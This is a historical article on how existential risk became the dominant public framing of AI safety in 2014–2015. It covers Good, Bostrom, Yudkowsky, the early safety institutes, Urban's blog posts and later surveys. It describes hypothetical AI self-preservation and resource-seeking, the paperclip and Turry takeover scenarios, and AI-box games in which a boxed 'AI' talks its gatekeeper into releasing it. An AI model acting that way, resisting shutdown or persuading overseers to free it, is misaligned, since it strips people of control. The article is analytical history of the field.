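# Existential risk as the main framing of AI safety in the mid-2010s

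## Background: AI safety before 2014

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. People in the field have never fully agreed on which harms it covers. In the mid-2010s the best-known answer was existential risk, the danger that advanced AI would kill everyone or ruin humanity's prospects for good. Many people outside computer science first heard of AI safety in those terms around 2014 and 2015, but the idea was much older. A mathematician set out its core in 1965, and a few writers developed it in the 2000s. By 2014, when AI systems could still do rather little, four small organisations were working on it.

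### What a framing is

A framing is a choice of what the problem is, whom it harms and what counts as solving it. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI program to decide which patients get extra care. The developers wanted to find the sickest patients, but they trained the program to predict medical bills because bills are easy to measure. Poor patients have smaller bills than equally sick patients with more money, so the program ranks them too low.

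An engineer may call this a defect, caused by a bad target and poor testing and fixed by improving both. A civil-rights lawyer may call it an injustice for which the hospital owes its poor patients a remedy, and may add that a more accurate program would still leave open who gets to install such programs and who can object. Someone who worries about far more capable systems may see it as a sign of worse to come. The program did what its developers told it to do, not what they meant, and a much more powerful system with the same flaw could do damage that nobody could stop or undo. On that view, repairing the hospital's program does little to solve the problem.

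These people can agree on every fact about the hospital and still disagree about where the next million dollars should go. The worry about worse harm to come also depends on more assumptions than the other two descriptions. Nobody can check in the hospital's records whether far more capable systems will arrive, whether they will share the flaw, or whether the damage would be permanent.

### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

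The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence roughly as an AI system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field of thought. Burden (2023) notes in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build one.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The hospital program is a small example of alignment failing. An aligned system may follow the values of one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so a system aligned with one party may still be unsafe for others.

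An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom presented the phrase as his own term in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a short notice to fellow technology enthusiasts, and added that ordinary risk management is unworkable for such risks.

### Good's argument of 1965

In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which gave the argument on which most later work rests. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion",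 which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

An article on Gizmodo calls this argument "a simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. By definition, a machine that beats people at everything beats them at designing machines, but this doesn't establish how quickly machines would then improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could become very slow, and "explosion" would be the wrong word. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities quickly. The volume collecting their exchange, along with a live debate from 2011 and later essays, is more than 700 pages long.

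Good was hopeful, and his paper opens by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. People quoting him can easily leave out his condition that the machine be docile, which matters most for safety. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, ends its quotation just before that condition, even though the condition is the focus of MIRI's work.

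*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by the writer Luke Muehlhauser, traces worry about AI risk back to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected that machines would at some stage take control. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1970 he argued that people could not simply rely on cutting the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He also called for an association to study the matter, but nobody founded an organisation of that kind for another thirty years.

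In the meantime, mostly futurists discussed the idea. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in 1993 for a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend, and he named human extinction as a possible result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic about the singularity, which he predicted for 2045. In a 2003 book, the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden finds Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable, because these futurists had neither a formal theory nor observations to support such large claims.

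### Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the 2000s

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation devoted to AI safety, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated mission until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose actions benefit humanity. He reasoned that the first AI able to rewrite itself would potentially hold nearly absolute physical power over the world, so everything depended on what it would choose to do with that power.

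Yudkowsky then proposed an answer to whose values such an AI should follow. Under "coherent extrapolated volition", it would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and only where those wishes agreed. He did not settle how much agreement would be enough. Over the following years the institute moved from building advanced AI to studying its dangers, and its formal mission changed in 2007. Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. He began the draft of a later essay by warning that "by far the greatest danger" of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it (Yudkowsky, 2006).

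Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed machine intelligence with nuclear war and molecular-scale engineering among the things that might determine whether humanity has a future. The next year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called superintelligence "the most important invention ever made" and distinguished its ethical problems from those of existing automation. The same paper introduced his best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent system is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it can make more by turning the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and that people who try to interfere will reduce the output. A badly chosen goal and enough power are sufficient for this result, even if the system hates no one.

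In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with most goals. In the same year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume that Bostrom co-edited with Milan Ćirković. It included Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which covered a worry previously discussed on mailing lists.

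Most of this work assumed that an AI would be an agent that chooses whichever action scores best, on average, against a fixed goal. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave this way, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would.

### The four organisations

Yudkowsky's institute was the oldest. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold the "Singularity" name along with its yearly conference, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, began from Good's argument and gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

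Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It had a wider remit than MIRI, studying large questions about humanity and its future, and it treated advanced AI as one threat among several. It also gave AI safety a base at an old university, which MIRI could not.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge grew out of a chance meeting between Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype, and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. Tallinn told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an AI accident a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to Rees, the astronomer who had been dismissive of the singularity nine years before. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced the three men's plan for a centre to study "extinction-level" risks from technology, including biotechnology, nanotechnology,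 extreme climate change and AI. Rees had written about catastrophic risk for years, so he could join without accepting Kurzweil's timetable.

Price thought machines could be dangerous without being malicious. In the Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), he said the danger would come once computers began using resources for purposes of their own, to the detriment of what people care about. He liked to compare humanity's position with that of gorillas, which are dying out because people shape the environment to suit themselves, without any particular hostility to gorillas. He admitted that this could sound like science fiction, and saw that as a further danger because it might keep serious researchers away. In *Existential Risk*, a public lecture given in February 2014, the founders Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) described the goal as bringing "a fraction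 of humanity's talents" to bear on long-term survival.

Tallinn founded the Future of Life Institute, the youngest of these organizations, in March 2014 with the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. It aimed to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI, and it also covered nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change. It put more emphasis than the others on reaching the public and practicing AI researchers.

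The early field was small and closely connected. Tallinn co-founded two of the four organisations, and Timelines Wiki names him and the investor Peter Thiel as key funders. It also says the field had close ties to transhumanism, a movement to extend human abilities and lifespans through technology, and that the two separated in the years after 2013. Many of the people who warned about superintelligence also hoped it would bring great benefits, which helps explain why they counted the loss of a splendid future as a catastrophe alongside the loss of the people now alive.

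### LessWrong and effective altruism

Much of the discussion took place online. In November 2006 Hanson started a blog called Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's posts there were the first material for LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that became one of the main places to discuss AI risk. The forum's regulars treated it as a practical problem that had to be solved in time. Muehlhauser's timeline appeared on LessWrong, and a reader, Wei Dai, replied that he doubted it had been worth writing, because knowing who first had an idea does little to help anyone decide what to do about it.

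Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most, was still young in 2013, when its links with the AI safety organisations grew stronger. MIRI later aligned itself with the movement's aims. Human extinction is an obvious candidate for donors who look for large problems that few people work on. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a large database of academic papers held about 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 under "human extinction". The comparison is a little unfair, because research on nuclear war or pandemics need not use that phrase, but it gave donors a memorable example of how neglected the subject was.

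### What AI could do in 2014

While these groups discussed machines that might outthink humans, existing AI had just begun to improve quickly. The improvement came from neural networks, a decades-old technique in which programs learn from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by a person. Around 2012, better hardware let researchers build much larger networks with many layers, an approach called deep learning, and performance in image recognition jumped. Burden reports that the computing power behind the leading systems, which had doubled about every two years since 1960, began to double every 3.4 months. He also reproduces a later count that puts the doubling time at 5.7 months until around 2015.

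AI systems remained narrow. Developers built a separate model for each job, and a network that recognised faces could do nothing else. When the University of Cambridge announced the new centre, it cited financial trading and face recognition as examples of progress. Language programs were also narrow, and a model trained to judge whether a text was favourable performed poorly at other tasks. A program first beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and single systems that could answer questions, write essays and produce computer code on request came later still. In 2014 nearly every AI professional would have agreed that the technology fell well short of general human ability.

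The people who warned about superintelligence had very few real failures to point to, and none that resembled the catastrophe they feared. Burden describes safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical. Of the thirteen dated entries in lukeprog's timeline, four draw on novels, stories or plays, and none describes an accident with a real machine. He was collecting ideas, so he had no reason to list accidents, but the entries still give a fair picture of what early writers had to work with.

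The closest thing to an experiment was a game in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI locked in a box, tried to persuade another person, playing its gatekeeper, to let it out. Timelines Wiki lists three such games between 2002 and 2005, and in each the gatekeeper let the AI out. These results are evidence against the idea that a human guard would be enough, since a superintelligence should be more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But all three games were conversations between people, and a sceptic in 2014 could fairly reply that no machine of the time could have held such a conversation.

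## How people first met AI safety in 2014 and 2015

Between May 2014 and November 2015, a newspaper article, a bestselling book, a billionaire's remarks, two long blog posts and a magazine profile brought the argument about superintelligence to people who had never visited LessWrong. Most of the writers presented AI safety as a question of human survival, although the earliest began with two much more immediate dangers.

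### The article in the Independent

In May 2014, the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek also signed it. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

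The four scientists discussed the dangers in order of how soon they might arrive. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy great wealth and great dislocation. Later, Good's intelligence explosion could lead to a loss of control. The scientists wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term effect depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

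They then asked what people would do if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought humanity's response to AI amounted to promising to leave the lights on. They complained that little serious research was under way outside a handful of non-profit institutes, naming MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. The biographical note doesn't mention that Tegmark helped found the last of these. They pointed readers worried about jobs to a book, but the four organisations they named for anyone wanting to join or support one had all formed around threats to humanity as a whole.

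Of the four, only Russell worked in AI. He had raised the subject on a conference panel in 2013, before the article and Bostrom's book, so the warning came from within AI as well as from philosophers and physicists. But Hawking was by far the most famous, and the newspaper put his name in the headline.

### *Superintelligence* and the people who recommended it

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and could cause human extinction. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes the book as a dense bestseller that did not claim much originality. He thought its contribution was to bring the discipline of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life.

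The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit treated the book as important, and its supporters compared it with *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides. Newspaper reviewers were more guarded. The Guardian's reviewer said that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that similar hopes for AI had failed in the 1960s, but still thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility. The Economist's reviewer thought the prospect of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking, even though it seemed remote. The Telegraph's reviewer found the book hard to read, which may help explain why so many people knew it through shorter versions.

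The shortest warnings came from Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla. In August 2014, before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was released in the US, he promoted it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". A Guardian headline that year quoted him as calling AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

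None of these remarks contained an argument, and the second was misleading because, unlike a demon, the machines that Bostrom and Price feared did not wish people harm. But Musk had built his reputation on technology, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an opponent of it. The same was true of Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. At a talk in China in March 2015, he recommended Bostrom's book and asked how people could fail to see what a huge challenge this was. Sam Altman, who would co-found OpenAI at the end of that year, called the book the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

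### Tim Urban's two blog posts

On 22 January 2015, Tim Urban published the first part of *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) on Wait But Why, his popular blog of long, jokey explanations. He introduced artificial intelligence as "the topic everyone in the world should be talking about", and published the second and final part before the end of the month. He presented himself as a newcomer who had been highly sceptical, since people build robots and could presumably switch them off, until he kept hearing "really smart people" talk about the danger.

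In that second part (Wait But Why, 2015), Urban pictured every species wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and a kind of immortality on the other. No species returns from extinction. None has yet reached immortality, but Bostrom's view was that any that did would stay there. In this picture, superintelligence would probably knock humanity off one side or the other. Urban wrote at length about the good outcome, including Kurzweil's hopes of reversing ageing, before he turned to extinction.

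Urban introduced existential risk as "the scariest two words in the English language". He showed a chart from one of Bostrom's talks and then told readers that the term typically means extinction. He said it "technically" also includes a future in which everyone suffers permanently, but he did not mention other ways humanity might survive and still lose its prospects, so readers who learned the term from him learned a narrower definition than Bostrom's.

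Urban also dealt quickly with other worries. Hawking and his colleagues had treated lost jobs as a danger in its own right, but Urban mentioned soaring unemployment only to set it aside, because he thought existential risk was "the only thing we should be obsessing over".

Tim Urban told a story to explain how a machine without malice could kill everyone. A company of fifteen people builds Turry, a machine that practises writing a friendly note to customers and improves with each attempt. Company rules forbid connecting such a system to the internet, but rivals are close behind, so the engineers connect it for an hour. A month later every human is dead, and the machine goes on to cover the Earth with stacks of neatly written notes. The story adds a commercial race to Bostrom's paperclip factory, along with a safety rule that sensible people break for an ordinary reason.

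Urban supported all this with a 2013 survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller questioned hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences. The median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of existing by 2040. Urban estimated from two other answers that superintelligence would take another twenty years, and presented 2060 as the experts' middle view. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would have a good or extremely good outcome, 17% a roughly neutral one and 31% a bad or extremely bad one. Urban merged "bad" with "extremely bad", so his readers could not tell how much of the 31% referred to catastrophe. The figures support his claim that experts expected AI to matter a great deal, but not the idea that it would lead to either immortality or extinction, since a moderately good or bad outcome would be neither.

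On the day Urban's second post appeared, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The AI Revolution*, reported that the first had been shared 22,000 times on social media and predicted that the pair would be the "go-to popular introduction to AI risk" for some years. One person who replied there had already thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but had considered it unlikely to be built. Urban's posts led this reader to suspect that it was quite likely to be built.

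In early February, Jason Kottke's *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) shared the posts with readers of his general-interest blog. In June the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations that had supplied the ideas in the posts, recommended them to newcomers too. Melody Guan's *Wait But Why* (2015) called them "a perfect primer for the layperson". A year later, another blogger's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Mike Industries, 2016) summed up the likeliest outcomes as "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality".

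### The New Yorker profile

Khatchadourian's profile appeared in November 2015. At the Future of Humanity Institute, he found meeting rooms named after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who had each helped prevent a nuclear war. He sensed that the staff believed a few technically minded people, working in obscurity and against general opinion, might save the world. He also traced Bostrom's path through the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and described him as driven by a wish to live forever as well as by fear of catastrophe.

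His article, "The Doomsday Invention", gave sceptics more room than Urban had. He reported that many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. He thought both sides had been caricatured, with headlines promising either doom or a reprieve from it, because the dispute had taken place on blogs and in the popular press instead of peer-reviewed journals.

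These introductions were all connected to Bostrom, so they were less independent than they looked. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, Urban took his main concepts from Bostrom, and Khatchadourian wrote about him. The Independent article came before the book and drew on Good and Vinge, but it directed readers to Bostrom's institute. Someone who came across all four in a year could easily have thought that four separate groups of experts had reached the same conclusion.

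Salvador Pueyo (2018), a critic of the period, thought the shared source had left something out. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, he observed that writers on the subject expected superintelligence to be either friendly or hostile, with the best or worst imaginable results, and blamed the hostile kind on technical failure. He therefore imagined a world in which engineers have solved the technical problem and advanced AI manages firms in a lightly regulated market. The firms that keep most of their earnings outgrow the rest. Wages and payments to owners both come out of those earnings, so competition drives wages down to bare subsistence and owners' income to nothing, even though no machine disobeys anyone. Pueyo's scenario relies on assumptions as bold as those in the story of Turry, including the assumption that human owners lose their place in the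 economy. But it exposes a gap in the division that Hawking and his colleagues had drawn, because who controls AI may still matter after the machines become very powerful.

### What later surveys of newcomers found

The popularity of a few articles does not show that most people came to AI safety through existential risk. Some evidence comes from a late 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety among other causes. The survey covered people involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims mainly to improve the far future. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that at most 217 people answered any one question.

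Half of those who answered had first met effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 or earlier, at a median age of 20. The related ideas were most often the rationality discussed on LessWrong and existential risk as Bostrom described it. The most common route was through a friend, partner or relative, which accounted for about a quarter of first contacts, although the dates and ideas seem to support the view that a generation arrived in the mid-2010s through Bostrom. No individual was named more than twice, so no single recruiter can explain the pattern.

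Fewer respondents named Bostrom's own work as their first contact than named a class at school or university, and nearly all of those classes were in philosophy. Only about 4% of respondents, roughly nine people, named a class, so the order could easily have been reversed, but the figure does show how few people began with Bostrom. Wait But Why did fairly well for a single blog, with half as many first contacts as Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Some of the blog's first contacts came through Urban's post on careers rather than his posts on AI.

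Bostrom's writings did much better on the survey's question about what had most helped respondents to do good. They were among the few influences that scored highly on several measures, along with Yudkowsky's and Singer's writings and a few organisations and local groups. Friends and teachers may have brought people in, and Bostrom may then have given many of them a reason to stay and a view of which problem mattered most.

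Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers invited mostly people whom they knew and expected to do a great deal of good, so the answers describe successful recruits. They leave out nearly everyone who read about extinction, found the idea absurd and lost interest. The median year of 2015 also partly reflects the survey's design. The foundation looked for people whom its advisers had first noticed since 2017, and newcomers usually took two to four years to be noticed. A similar survey in 2015 might well have produced a median of 2010 or 2011. Finally, respondents described how they met effective altruism and related ideas, so a person who began with Singer on global poverty and reached AI safety three years later would still be counted under the earlier date.

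In the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey, which drew on a wider group, 26% of supporters of AI and other long-term causes had first heard of effective altruism through the LessWrong forum, compared with 12% of the whole sample. Otherwise, the two groups had discovered the movement in much the same ways.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Both surveys questioned people who had already joined. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) used New York Times articles to study the views of the public at large. From more than three million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016, Fast and Horvitz extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total. For each paragraph, they paid three people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether it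 was really about AI, how optimistic it was, and which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One concern was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

The share of AI articles voicing that fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. Coverage of AI as a whole also rose steeply after 2009, so readers met the fear more often for both reasons. To check whether the trend extended beyond one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs, ran it on comments from Reddit, a large discussion site, and found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

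The trend is based on only 231 mentions of losing control, which Fast and Horvitz found in thirty years of coverage. That is less than 3% of the paragraphs they collected. Because many concerns were rare, they counted a concern as present if at least one of the three readers ticked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI, where about one label in five was wrong. If readers made mistakes about loss of control at the same rate, more than forty of the 231 labels would be wrong. The category is also broader than existential risk. It includes a 2009 article about computer scientists debating limits on research into systems for tasks ranging from waging war to chatting with customers.

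Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fears about jobs rose sharply in recent years, and hopes for AI in medicine also grew. An ordinary reader of the Times in 2015 would therefore have seen extinction mentioned occasionally, in generally optimistic coverage of driverless cars and medical diagnosis. The keywords most closely tied to AI articles between 2010 and 2015 include "doomsday", along with "start-ups" and "e-learning".

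### Why existential risk came first for so many newcomers

People first met AI safety as a question of existential risk partly because the four organisations were founded out of concern for humanity's survival. A student or journalist looking for specialists found them, as readers of the Independent did. The technology of the time also raised few competing concerns. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, for example, did not publish its well-known report on racial bias in criminal sentencing software until 2016. The lack of competing concerns is a weaker explanation than it appears, because weapons and jobs were already available as subjects in May 2014, and neither gave AI safety its public image.

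Fast and Horvitz date the surge in coverage of AI to the end of 2009, nearly five years before Musk's tweet. They suggest it may have been caused by the revival of neural networks and by a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had helped lead that meeting. The fame of Hawking and Musk still helped, probably by leading people who would never read a philosophy book to associate AI with extinction.

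Celebrity explains less about who joined the field, just as few of the millions who read *Silent Spring* became ecologists. The best explanation of who joined comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which treats people drawn together by effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members spread their ideas through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* there, moves on to the forums and ends up at a company that builds language models. The survey answers fit this account well because they include many personal contacts and no dominant recruiter.

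The evidence for this explanation is limited because Open Philanthropy found its respondents through the same community, and so would naturally hear about friends and forums. Much of the community's infrastructure was also new or missing in 2014, and some of its funding arrived only in 2022, from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. A close community therefore better explains how the framing lasted than how it began. The framing did last, and Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) still credits Bostrom with first setting out alignment as a separate task of preventing disaster. Distance from universities also had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.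 Khatchadourian had seen an early form of that problem in 2015, when the argument was taking place almost entirely outside the journals.

### Where the framing was dominant and where it was not

By the end of 2015, people who had come to AI safety through LessWrong, or through a friend in that circle, would usually have understood it to mean preventing an existential catastrophe. So would many people who knew the subject only from Urban or Musk. This second group was probably far larger, though nobody counted it. Effective altruists were more divided, since many had joined to help the poor and saw AI as one cause among several.

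Newspaper readers mostly heard about AI as a promising technology with some risks. Among AI researchers, the existential risk framing was a rather unpopular minority view. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, all played down the danger at the time, and the open letter that many researchers signed in January 2015 was about making AI robust and beneficial. Russell's standing as a textbook author did not settle the matter for younger colleagues, some of whom associated him with an older style of AI that deep learning was replacing. By about 2016, open mockery had given way to politeness. One researcher from those years remembers telling strangers at conferences about trying to stop AI from killing everyone. The strangers would say that was cool, then describe their own work on computer vision.

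## The existential-risk view: catastrophes humanity can recover from and those it cannot

Humanity can recover from some disasters, including ones that kill tens of millions of people, but not from others. Bostrom based the idea of existential risk on that difference in 2002, more than a decade before Musk and Urban brought it to a mass audience. He argued that unrecoverable disasters need their own category and method. In 2013 he added that anyone trying to help humanity as a whole should usually make preventing them the first priority.

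### Endurable and terminal risks

Bostrom measured a risk by how many people it threatens (scope), how badly it would hurt each of them (intensity) and how probable it is. He then sorted risks by scope and intensity in a grid of six cells. A stolen car is a personal risk that its victim can endure, while death is a personal risk that he called "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is his example of a global risk that humanity can endure. Existential risks belong in the last cell, global and terminal, which he marked with an X.

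A group "endures" a disaster, in his sense, if it can recover from the damage or find a way to cope. A terminal disaster either kills the people it strikes or permanently harms them so badly that they lose most of their chance of living as they wish. For one person, a life sentence in prison is terminal. A disaster could therefore be terminal for humanity even if billions of people survived.

Bostrom classed some very large catastrophes as endurable because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from them. His examples included a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade. He called both extremely horrible and noted that they could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. He also considered a nuclear war between India and Pakistan endurable, but thought humanity might not have recovered from an all-out war between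 the United States and the Soviet Union.

Bostrom wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this way of thinking, argues in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that genocide already fits Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, because people who commit it want to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth. The chapter is right that the loss is permanent. To classify genocide as a local catastrophe, Bostrom has to assume that the survivors can still achieve most of what humanity might have achieved. That is probably true if achievement is measured as a single total for humanity, but much less obvious if each people's future matters separately.

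### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom's main practical reason for treating existential risks separately was that people cannot manage them by trial and error. People learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by suffering losses, working out what had gone wrong and doing better the next time, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do better. He concluded that societies must foresee new threats and pay for prevention before any harm occurs, and he thought respect for national sovereignty did not excuse failing to do so. He also expected markets to supply too little prevention, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

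The first atomic bomb test illustrates the method Bostrom wanted. Some people at the time feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project, ordered a study of the question before the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not be sure, and running the test would have been a poor way to find out.

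Bostrom's claim about trial and error is narrower than it first seems, because people can learn from smaller disasters of the same type. He granted this in a footnote, noting that small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the chance of a large one, but he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages: a disaster starts, grows to a global scale and then reaches everyone. People can prevent the start, respond before the disaster becomes global, or make sure that some groups survive. A pandemic that killed everyone would have to get past all of these defences, and earlier pandemics give people some practice with at least the first two. Trial and error fails completely only when no smaller disasters of the same type have come before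 the fatal one, or when the fatal one passes through the stages too fast for anyone to react.

Acting in advance has dangers too, and Bostrom was more open about them in 2013. Governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, costly and oppressive security agencies, or limits on the freedoms that keep societies sane. He thought clumsy attempts at foresight could easily increase existential risk overall. This concedes a lot, because the case for foresight assumes that somebody can exercise it well.

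### Four ways to lose the future

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. He defined the other three in terms of "posthumanity", a society of people greatly enhanced by technology. In a crunch, for instance, human life goes on but never becomes posthuman. This made the scheme awkward for anyone who did not want to become posthuman. Bostrom listed superintelligence both as a bang, because it might annihilate everyone, and as a shriek, because it might take over and pursue faulty goals.

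In 2013, Bostrom revised the scheme by extending the scope of a risk to include later generations. The widest ordinary scope became "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future people. He also renamed terminal severity "crushing" and classed existential risks as those that are both crushing and pan-generational. He left room at the edge of the new grid for "hellish" severity, meaning fates much worse than death, but did not explore it.

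He also replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much control over nature, and nearly as productive an economy, as any civilisation could feasibly have. He used this concept to define four classes of existential risk.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, level off, or rise and collapse again and again.
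- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can later put right, so it achieves only a small part of what it could have.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them permanently.

By "humanity" he meant intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants who had evolved into another species would still count. If humanity flourished for as long as physics allowed and then died out, he would call that an existential success rather than a catastrophe. He included subsequent ruination mostly for completeness, because people alive now can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

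In three of these classes, intelligent life survives, at least for a long time, yet extinction got nearly all the attention. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion had dealt only with extinction. In January 2015, Urban told his readers that existential risk typically means extinction. That same month, Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, found the same narrow meaning in most of the literature. Even the Cambridge centre's website defined an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the whole species. Torres pointed out that Bostrom had encouraged this usage, since his 2002 paper also describes an existential risk as one in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled".

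Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, advised people to say "extinction risk" when they meant extinction, because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. A later forum post, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, repeated the advice and added that people also confuse existential risks with global catastrophic risks, a much wider group. But a newcomer who heard only about extinction would have had little reason to think that an unshakeable dictatorship belonged to the same subject.

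### Parfit's three outcomes

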